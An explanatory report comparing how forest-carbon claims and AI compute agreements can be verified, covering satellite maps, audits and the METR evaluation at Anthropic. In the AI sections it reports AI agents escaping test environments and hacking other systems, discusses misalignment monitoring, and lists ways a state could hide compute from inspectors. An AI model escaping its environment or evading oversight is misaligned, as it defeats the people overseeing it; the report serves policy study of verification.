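The total also depends on what counts as forest and what counts as losing it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization calls land forest if trees cover at least 10 per cent of it, and it includes timber plantations, so a plantation that a company cuts and replants still counts as forest. Global Forest Change, the University of Maryland's worldwide map, records tree cover of any kind and marks a loss when the canopy disappears, whether from logging, fire or a plantation harvest. Users choose how much canopy land must have to count as forest. Brazil's official Amazon figures count only the clearing of old-growth forest, in patches larger than 6.25 hectares.

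The next table applies four rules to the same invented district in the same year.

| What happened | Any loss, canopy above 10% | Any loss, canopy above 30% | Lasting loss, canopy above 10% | Lasting loss, canopy above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense forest cleared for pasture | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Open woodland (20% canopy) cleared for crops | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Dense timber plantation cut and replanted | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
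| Dense forest burned, now growing back | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (hectares) | 11,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 |

All four totals are correct. A campaigner who compared the first total with a government's figure of 4,000 hectares could accuse the government of hiding 7,000 hectares, and the government could reply that the campaigner had counted a tree farm. Such arguments are common because UN rules let each country choose its own definition of forest, and sharper satellite images would not end them.

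### Do global maps miss clearing?

Mitchard and colleagues objected to both the map and the control areas that West's group used in its evidence against private forest projects. West's group had counted pixels in Global Forest Change. The map's makers warn against using pixel counts for definitive estimates of area, and meant the map to guide where analysts place their sample points.

The effect on a project's score follows from a formula. Take a control area and a project area of equal size:

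saving on the map = true saving × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the wet tropics, the map's makers estimate that it detects 83 per cent of real clearing and wrongly marks 0.2 per cent of intact forest as cleared. If the control area lost 1,000 hectares and the project area lost 200, the map would show a saving of 662 hectares instead of 800. Correcting this means raising the estimate by about a fifth, which makes little difference to projects that claimed several times what they saved.

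The problem looks far worse in dry African woodland. Mitchard and colleagues took a detection rate of 19 per cent and a false alarm rate of 8 per cent from a study of southern Africa. At those rates, only 11 per cent of any saving would be visible. West estimated a saving in Africa equal to 16 per cent of the developers' baseline, and Mitchard and colleagues suggested that the true figure could be well over 100 per cent.

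That correction is too strong. Dividing 16 by 0.11 gives about 145 per cent of the baseline, more than the developers could have claimed if all clearing had stopped. The false alarm rate also conflicts with the same study's finding that the map showed only a fifth of the real loss. A map that marked 8 per cent of all intact forest as cleared would show far too much loss. But even without the false alarms, the map detects only one cleared hectare in five. The objection is therefore serious for dry woodland and weak for rainforest. Six of the paper's eleven authors, including Mitchard, worked for the forest-mapping company Space Intelligence, and the paper recommends that researchers use locally tuned maps.

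Swinfield and colleagues tested the claim that developers' own maps pick up clearing that global maps miss. They compared the developers' certified figures for 36 project areas with the European Union's global map of tropical moist forest. The global map recorded more clearing, with a median loss of 0.26 per cent a year against 0.17 per cent in the certified figures.

Much of that gap came from definitions. The European figure counted any loss of undisturbed forest. When the researchers included forest that was already degraded at the start, and counted only losses that lasted more than two and a half years, the rates fell and no longer differed significantly from the developers'. This test does not show that developers chose their maps to record less clearing, although they do benefit when a map misses clearing inside the project, because each missed hectare counts as a hectare saved.

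The test could not cover the reference areas, where developers had not reported clearing. The criticism about dry woodland also stands, because the European map covers moist forest and isn't the one West's group used for Africa. But the six evaluations in the synthesis used several maps, including a Brazilian one, and found over-crediting with all of them, so a blind spot in one map can't explain the finding.

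### When better detection looked like more logging

Mitchard and colleagues also noted that Global Forest Change had become more sensitive over time. A new method and a new satellite, Landsat 8, caused a jump in detections after 2012, especially of small clearings. Two forests could look the same on the map until then and different afterwards, even if what people were doing on the ground had not changed.

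A large dispute of this kind had already taken place in Europe. In July 2020 a team at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reported in *Nature* that the area of forest harvested in the EU had been 49 per cent larger in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015. The Commission was then preparing a new forest strategy, and the result suggested that member states were cutting into a store of carbon that the EU's climate plans relied on.

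The team had used a satellite map called Global Forest Change. In April 2021 *Nature* published a reply by 30 scientists from 13 countries, led by Marc Palahí of the European Forest Institute. They argued that the satellite record had become more sensitive during the period, and that the team had mistaken storm and drought damage for logging. In 2022 Johannes Breidenbach and colleagues checked the map for Finland and Sweden against more than 120,000 observations from the two countries' field inventories. They found that the map's ability to detect harvests rose abruptly after 2015, but the harvested area did not.

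A modest improvement in detection can create a false increase in the mapped harvest. If loggers cut 100,000 hectares every year and the map's detection rate rises from 60 to 85 per cent, the mapped harvest rises by 42 per cent, from 60,000 to 85,000 hectares.

Foresters could settle the Nordic case because they had been measuring the same countries on the ground for the national inventories. Correcting the mistaken outside finding therefore depended on the governments' own records. Few tropical countries have comparable inventories, and a government accused of rising deforestation has an interest in claiming that the satellite has only become better at detecting it.

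### Governments against the messenger

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) has mapped clearing in the Amazon since 1988. It runs a yearly survey, which produces the official figure, and a faster alert system that directs enforcement officers to new clearings. The alerts rose steeply in mid-2019, a few months after President Jair Bolsonaro took office, and the area flagged in June was 88 per cent larger than in June 2018.

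Bolsonaro told foreign journalists in July that the figures were lies and suggested that INPE's director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, was working for some non-governmental organisation. Galvão defended the data in public, and the government dismissed him on 2 August. Officials were right that INPE does not design the alerts to measure area, and that clouds can push a clearing from one month's count into the next. In November INPE published its yearly survey, which does not have that weakness. The survey recorded 9,762 square kilometres of clearing in the year to July 2019, about 30 per cent more than the year before.

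The government removed the director but couldn't suppress the finding, because INPE's staff kept publishing and foreign scientists could check their results against free images. The government could still choose when to release results. INPE's report for 2021, which showed the most clearing in 15 years, was dated 27 October but was released only on 18 November, after the Glasgow climate summit had ended.

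In late 2019 David Gaveau, a French scientist who had worked in Indonesia for years, mapped that year's fires there from satellite images and put the burned area at about 1.6 million hectares. The government had reported around 940,000 up to then. Early in 2020 the authorities ordered him to leave the country, citing his visa. The government later put the total for the whole year at about 1.65 million hectares, and in 2021 Gaveau and his co-authors published a more detailed map showing 3.1 million.

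In September 2022 Indonesia's environment ministry told its national parks and conservation offices to refuse services to Erik Meijaard and four other foreign researchers, who had disputed the minister's claim that orangutan numbers would grow in a newspaper article. The dispute was not about satellite data, but a government can block ground checks of satellite data in the same way. A scientist abroad can map a forest without anyone's permission, but counting orangutans, or checking whether a dark patch is a burn scar or a flooded field, requires a visa and a permit from the government being checked.

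### From cooling fans to chips

Chips, unlike trees, are hidden inside buildings, so an analyst has to estimate a data centre's computing capacity from what the building needs to run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three outside signs that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Cooling equipment is the most useful visible feature for estimating how many chips a site holds, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the cooling units, measure the fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. That gives the power available to the computers, which analysts divide by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server, to estimate the number of chips.

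Epoch AI used this method on Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) sets out the main steps, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the dates and the occupancy rate. Results are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

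| Step | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity for computing | 286 megawatts in four buildings | Cooling units in satellite images |
| Allowance for empty racks | About 216 megawatts | Reported occupancy of 76% in the area |
| Buildings already running | Three of the four, 170 megawatts | Fans, vapour and parked cars in the images |
| Number and type of chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Estimates of Huawei's sales, with a four-month delay before use |
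| Performance | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's disclosures |

Epoch AI left out the campus's third zone because it has far fewer cooling towers, though its buildings are nearly identical. Analysts relied partly on coloured ghost images around the fans to judge that a building was running. These appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different instant, and the spinning blades move in between.

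Horinger has roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would be between 3 and 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact. China's site is far behind at either end of that range, so the estimate is precise enough for its purpose.

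Satellite images would be much less useful for a treaty. If China declared 10,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, the images would be good evidence of a lie. If it declared 40,000, half of Epoch AI's central estimate, the figure would fall within the estimate's range and nobody could prove it false.

Errors can arise at different steps of the estimate. According to the makers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be as much as twice or half what the model predicts, but where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 per cent of it. At Google's site in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. But in Wisconsin the analysts first mistook Microsoft's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The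 type of chip is a bigger weakness at Horinger, because no image shows it. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei filled the racks with the chips it was selling a few months earlier, but a state that wanted to mislead could install older or better ones.

### What an image leaves out

Even an exact chip count would not show what the chips were doing. At 40 per cent utilisation, Horinger's chips could pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days at the low end of Epoch AI's range and one day at the high end, counting 8-bit operations. The error range therefore hardly matters for a cap on training. The site would also look the same from above if it spent the year answering users' questions. Forest monitors have an easier task here because the cleared hectares they see are what they need to count.

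Images also do not show who is renting a site's chips, and they show little about what some buildings contain. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI says one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

Satellites are better at following a known site than at finding a new one. Epoch AI learns of most data centres from announcements, news reports and existing databases before studying the images. It recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi after reading that the company had built in that county. In an earlier count, its catalogue covered 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 46 per cent of AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The two measures differ slightly, but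 part of the rise comes from better searching, so treating it all as new construction would repeat the European mistake.

### How small or scattered can a site be?

The best current answer for unannounced sites comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which studies where each way of enforcing an AI agreement stops working. It puts the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need.

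| H100-equivalents | Power | What the site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A site with 10,000 chips is unusual enough to stand out, but one with a tenth as many can blend in. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. There are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, while millions of customers draw 100 kilowatts.

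The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. It found every site above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they would be looking for sites that people were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out if a state conceals them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. MIRI is more optimistic and thinks a hidden site of 100,000 chips would be easy to find.

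In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues were more hopeful about infrared images, because chips give off heat that is hard to mask. They also listed ways to evade detection, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data centre inside a power plant. Baker and colleagues add underwater sites. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also give off heat, so heat alone does not show that a site is an AI data centre.

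Sales records limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips for a hidden cluster. That offers little reassurance, because 9,000 H100s, just below the satellite detection limit, could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

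A state could also split the training across many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with around 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 5 megawatts, and twenty of them would have 100,000 chips. Connections between cities are slow, but newer algorithms let the chips exchange updates much less often. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training across several clusters from training on computers contributed by a community. They think both make runs harder to detect and to shut down. A government breaking a treaty would want to use several clusters, because it could keep control of the machines.

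Nobody has publicly shown that training across distant sites works at the largest scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Training such a model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10²⁴ cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The paper warns that if the method keeps scaling, outsiders could become unable to spot the largest runs within a decade. Forest monitors already have trouble spotting small farmers' plots.

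### Who has to accept the finding?

Images taken by outsiders have already shown AI companies making false claims or breaking the law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved the data centre's opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

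In the other case, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from a plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from that October showed 12. The pictures had an effect because a permit fixed the number, anyone could count the turbines, and local authorities could refuse the company its next permit.

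Brazil in 2019 had satellite images at least as good, but there was no authority above the president to act on them. Clearing in the Amazon rose again in each of the next two years while INPE kept measuring it. Galvão returned to public office in January 2023, as head of the national research council, after Brazilians elected a different president. A government that hid a data centre could likewise call the images mistaken, and foreigners could not force it to allow an inspection.

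## Who pays the inspectors, and what can they demand?

Inspectors on the ground can check what satellites miss if they have a right of access and no reason to overlook what they find. Auditors have visited private forest projects from the start. They walked through the forests, interviewed villagers and read the financial records, but still approved claims that were on average about four times too high.

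### How a forest project passes its audit

The developer picks an auditing firm, negotiates a price and pays the bill. Verra accepts only firms accredited for this work. The firm first validates the project by checking that its design and baseline follow one of Verra's approved methods. Later, every year or every few years, an auditor verifies how much forest is still standing. Its staff visit the site, remeasure some of the trees, check the developer's maps and calculations, and list points for the developer to correct. When the developer has dealt with them, the auditor signs off, and Verra reviews the file and issues the credits for a fee of roughly 20 US cents each.

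An auditor who refuses to sign may lose the client, and Verra earns no fee on credits it doesn't issue. Buyers might want a stricter count, but they have no say in choosing the auditor. Verra limits how many years in a row one firm can verify the same project, but the developer also hires the next firm.

Auditors could object if, for example, a reference area was steeper than the method allowed, field crews had measured trees badly, or the calculations were wrong. But they checked the work against the method, and the approved methods allowed a wide range of baselines for the same forest, so an auditor had no grounds for telling a developer to use a lower one.

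Few firms are accredited to audit forest projects, and developers have waited months for an audit. The shortage ought to make auditors more willing to challenge developers, because a firm with a queue of clients can more easily risk losing one. But it also leaves auditors less time for each project and makes it harder for Verra to suspend a careless firm without delaying audits.

### The Kariba project

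The Kariba project set out to protect nearly 2 million acres of forest around Lake Kariba in Zimbabwe. Carbon Green Investments (CGI) developed it, and the Swiss firm South Pole handled the carbon accounting and sold many of the credits. Verra suspended the project in October 2023, after an article in the *New Yorker* alleged financial misconduct and raised doubts about the credits.

The project used VM0009, the method with the S-shaped forecast of clearing. VM0009 required the developer to periodically compare the forecast with actual clearing in the reference area. If the forecast had been too high, the developer kept the extra credits but received fewer in later years until the reduction offset the excess.

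Verra published its review of the carbon accounting in September 2025. Clearing in the reference area had been far below the forecast, and 15.2 million of the 26.8 million credits issued were excess.

| Tonnes that auditors had verified | Millions | What Verra did |
|---|---|---|
| Excess credits that buyers had already used | 10.32 | Left them valid |
| Excess credits still in buyers' accounts | 4.90 | Invited the holders to cancel them |
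| Other credits issued | 11.60 | Left them valid |
| Verified but never issued as credits | 10.08 | Said it would remove them for good |
| Held in reserve against fires and other losses | 5.05 | Said it would cancel them all |
| Total | 41.96 | |

(The rows are rounded.)

So Verra had issued about 2.3 times as many credits as the corrected forecast justified. This test is lenient, because Verra kept the developer's reference area and only replaced the forecast clearing there with the actual clearing. It did not check whether people would have cleared the project's own forest at the same rate without the project.

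Verra could no longer make the correction because CGI had withdrawn the project from Verra's registry, leaving no later credits to reduce. It instead asked CGI to buy 15.2 million credits from other projects and cancel them. Verra had said earlier that it could require compensation, and could suspend a developer's account for unethical or illegal behaviour. By 2025 CGI had no active projects on the registry, so suspending its account would have had little effect.

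CGI disputed the findings. REDD-Monitor's *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project* quotes a letter in which CGI pointed out that the credits had passed five audits and asked why Verra had noticed nothing at the time. CGI also asked for the data behind the review and for a freeze on the compensation process. South Pole maintains that it applied VM0009 correctly, and blames the decision to let the project withdraw. Both companies had sold the credits, but their accounts fit Verra's findings. The auditors had checked a forecast that the rules allowed, and the rules relied on a later correction that the developer could avoid by withdrawing the project.

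Much of the loss fell on people who had no part in the audits. South Pole had 2.5 million of the unused credits cancelled, according to CarbonPlan's *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting*. Companies that had used Kariba credits to call themselves carbon neutral, including Volkswagen, Nespresso and TotalEnergies, still hold valid certificates but faced legal and reputational risk, according to illuminem's summary. Unless CGI pays, nobody will make up for the 10.3 million tonnes of emissions that buyers had already counted as offset.

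Verra then asked the firms that had audited the project to review their own work in light of the other allegations, about trophy hunting, missing money and the share that went to local communities. The firms found no evidence that the project had broken the rules. Verra acknowledged that CGI's withdrawal had stopped them from collecting new evidence, so they could only reread what they had gathered in their original audits, years before the allegations.

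### What changes when the regulator pays

We can't tell from Kariba how much the auditors' dependence on their client mattered, because an honest auditor could have approved the same forecast. Measuring that effect requires changing who hires the auditor while keeping everything else the same. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) came close to this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

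Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants over two years. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the others under the old ones. In the reformed group:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool;
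- technicians from independent institutions repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same firms' work under both sets of rules, so the firms knew how to measure smoke and had chosen not to report it accurately.

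Plants in the reformed group also responded, cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot, because an auditor who expects someone to measure the same chimney again has a strong reason to be accurate. In a forest, a second technician can remeasure tree trunks or the area still standing, but not the clearing that would have happened without a project. Better-paid and better-supervised auditors would therefore have fixed only the smaller part of the over-crediting.

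### Independence and authority

The UN experts who assess a country's reference level don't depend on that country, but they can't reject its figure. A project auditor has more formal power, because Verra issues no credits without an auditor's signature, but the auditor also has a strong reason not to use that power.

Inspectors need to be independent, but the authority to act on their findings can belong to another organisation. The Gujarat auditors could not punish anyone, but their reports went to a regulator that could. The UN experts' report on Guyana likewise became more influential when ICVCM, which could withhold its quality label, cited it. This arrangement works only if the evidence reaches the organisation with that authority.

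Member states fund the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. They pay dues set by a common scale, so no power plant hires its own inspector. The agency's inspectors have legal rights of access, and its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council. But a state may refuse individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones, and the IAEA could only protest.

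### An outside team at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has come closer than most outsiders to inspecting an AI company's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its members interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

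Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

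The gap between those two figures would matter for a promise to slow down. To return to its earlier pace, Anthropic would have to slow by 47 per cent if the first figure is right and by 29 per cent if the second is. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, from which a competitor could learn what was worth trying. METR did publish a table of the kinds of evidence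 it could not discuss.

West's group of forest researchers could challenge Verra's auditors because project documents and satellite images were public, and Mitchard's group could then find mistakes in West's calculations. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence in this way.

Anthropic also withdrew partway through a planned check, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. A government negotiating over the pace of AI might well ask for that breakdown.

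### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic and METR differed over how to describe the speed-up. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

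The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR could not have ordered that change, and the filing doesn't show whether the review caused it.

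In an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

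METR published unwelcome conclusions under terms that gave the company a good deal of control. A forest auditor with a fee at stake might not have published them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei, who had proposed embedding evaluators in every leading AI company and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have more power than evaluators currently do, because a bank can't send its supervisor away and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to change its conduct.

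Gyges is right about authority. The charge about independence is harder to judge. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have "employee-like access" and set out criteria for evaluators, including that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But the companies want to hire the people who understand frontier AI research well enough to audit it. One member of METR's November team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, much as an auditor might fear losing a client.

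Random assignment on the Gujarat model would need a larger pool of evaluators. Anthropic named only two others it was already working with, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. As for authority, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the company and read the unredacted report.

### What the European Commission can demand

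The AI Act has given the European Commission legal powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market.

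Refusing access or supplying false information can cost a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. UN forest experts and METR lack these powers.

On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The case may show where the Commission's authority ends, because the Act exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in question. METR saw data on Anthropic's unreleased models without any power to compel the company, whereas the Commission may have to wait until a model is on the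 market to use its broad powers.

A treaty would face a further obstacle. The Commission has leverage over companies because they want European customers, but a government running a secret military project has no licence that could be taken away.

### Inspecting something that the inspector could steal

Inspectors can't take a forest with them, and its owner loses little if their measurements become public. But a model's weights can be copied. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 750 billion parameters take up 750 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Research ideas are even easier to take, because an engineer can remember them. A list of chips and their connections could also show a rival where to aim a missile or a cyberattack, and in an agreement between the United States and China, some of the inspectors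 would work for the rival.

Older treaties dealt with a milder conflict between inspection and secrecy. Under the chemical weapons ban, a state that receives a surprise inspection may cover equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to rooms that the inspectors pick at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. No state has requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in a serious dispute.

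The AI proposals go further and try to let inspectors confirm a claim without reading the files behind it. In the sealed evaluations and re-running of jobs described earlier, the equipment reports only a score or whether two results match. Inspectors also don't have to check every job.

In the earlier example, ten sites have 216 million chip-hours between them over 90 days, and a forbidden run would use 3.2 per cent of the total. Suppose the operator hides the run under false entries in its register. It first makes a cryptographic commitment to the whole register, so it can't change the entries later. Inspectors then pick chip-hours at random and re-run the jobs listed for them. Each pick has a 96.8 per cent chance of missing the false entries, so the chance that 93 picks all miss them is 0.968⁹³, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors learn only whether the 93 jobs match their descriptions,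 not what the jobs contained. The 5 per cent figure assumes that a re-run always exposes a false entry, which the small pilots so far can't establish for large clusters.

It also assumes that the inspectors choose the entries and the operator can't refuse. On average, three of the 93 entries picked would come from the hidden run. An operator with the right to decline individual requests, as Anthropic had with METR, would need to decline only those three to keep the run hidden. A treaty would therefore have to treat a refusal as a failed check unless the operator could prove the entry in some other way.

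## What happened to payments when results were disputed or reversed?

Under REDD+, buyers have paid for very few of the results that passed every check. By late 2026, according to the UNFCCC, 25 countries had reported reductions totalling 14.69 billion tonnes of CO2, and 22 of them had met every condition for payment on 14.57 billion tonnes. The two main international funds that buy such results have paid for about 1 per cent of those 14.57 billion tonnes.

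### Why most tonnes went unpaid

The gap is not new. *From reference levels to results*, a study for FAO by Sandker, Neeff and colleagues (2022), found that countries had reported 11.5 billion tonnes to the UN but only 146 million under the stricter rules of the World Bank's Carbon Fund and ART, the programme that credited Guyana.

The Green Climate Fund, the UN climate treaty's main fund for developing countries, opened a pilot programme in 2017 that offered $5 a tonne for emission reductions made between the end of 2013 and the end of 2018, according to the fund's *REDD+ results-based payments pilot*. Eight countries had used up the money by the end of 2020, while four more had proposals waiting. The country figures in the fund's *Special Study on REDD+ results based-payment projects* (2024) add up to 95.9 million tonnes and $497 million, though the study's text gives a total of 101 million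 tonnes. The eight countries had achieved about 2.5 billion tonnes of reductions over those years, according to the fund's *GCF results-based payments* (2022), so the pilot paid for roughly one tonne in 26.

The fund also reduced payments when it had doubts. It scored each proposal out of 48 and multiplied the tonnes offered by the share of points the proposal earned, so a country that scored 36 could sell only three-quarters of the tonnes it offered.

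| Buyer | Tonnes paid for (millions) | Compared with the 14.69 billion reported |
|---|---|---|
| Green Climate Fund pilot | 95.9 | 0.7% |
| World Bank Carbon Fund | 47 to 55 | 0.3 to 0.4% |
| Central African Forest Initiative, to Gabon | 5 | 0.03% |
| Donors to Brazil's Amazon Fund | about 300 | 2% |

The range for the Carbon Fund comes from two counts. Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks public climate money, reports payments of $235 million to ten countries, or 47 million tonnes at $5 each. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's early 2026 presentation, *Excess ER Monetization & carbon market transaction readiness*, lists 54.6 million paid tonnes from only five countries, so the two probably define payment differently. The Gabon figure is from CAFI's *Results at a Glance* (2026). The Amazon Fund figure is the $1.5 billion that donors have deposited divided by $5 a tonne, the price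 the fund has used. The percentages give only a sense of scale, because the UN total does not include every tonne these buyers paid for.

A shortage of money explains much of this. At $5 a tonne, the eligible results would cost $73 billion. Governments and other donors have pledged $6.3 billion to the multilateral REDD+ funds since 2008, and much of that paid for preparation. The Green Climate Fund has since made its results-based payments permanent and raised its price to $8 a tonne, according to its *Forests get a boost from new GCF policy on REDD+ results-based payments*. At that price, the eligible results would cost $117 billion.

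Buyers are also scarce for results that passed a stricter audit, so money is not the whole explanation. The five countries in the World Bank presentation had 20.5 million verified tonnes left after the Carbon Fund bought its share. In November 2025, Côte d'Ivoire agreed to sell some of its surplus for up to $23 million to Emergent, a non-profit intermediary, but it was still looking for buyers for another 7 million tonnes. The presentation attributes the lack of buyers to lingering doubts about the quality of credits. It also describes ministries that were unsure who could sign and officials who had never negotiated such a sale. Participants at the UNFCCC summit in Nairobi called the period between having a working system and getting paid a "transition gap".

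Payment also comes late. In April 2020 the Green Climate Fund paid Brazil $96 million for reductions in 2014 and 2015, although *Brazil to receive first-ever results-based REDD+ payment, but concerns remain* (Sax, 2019) reported unease among board members and observer groups. By the time the money arrived, yearly clearing in the Amazon had risen by about 30 per cent. The fund was buying past results, so it had no reason to withhold the money, but the payment rewarded a policy that a new government was abandoning.

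### Norway and Indonesia

Norway pledged up to $1 billion to Indonesia in May 2010. The first instalments were for preparation and new policies, and later ones were to pay for verified emission reductions. The two governments took about a decade to agree on the first verified result, a reduction of 11.2 million tonnes for 2016–2017, worth $56 million.

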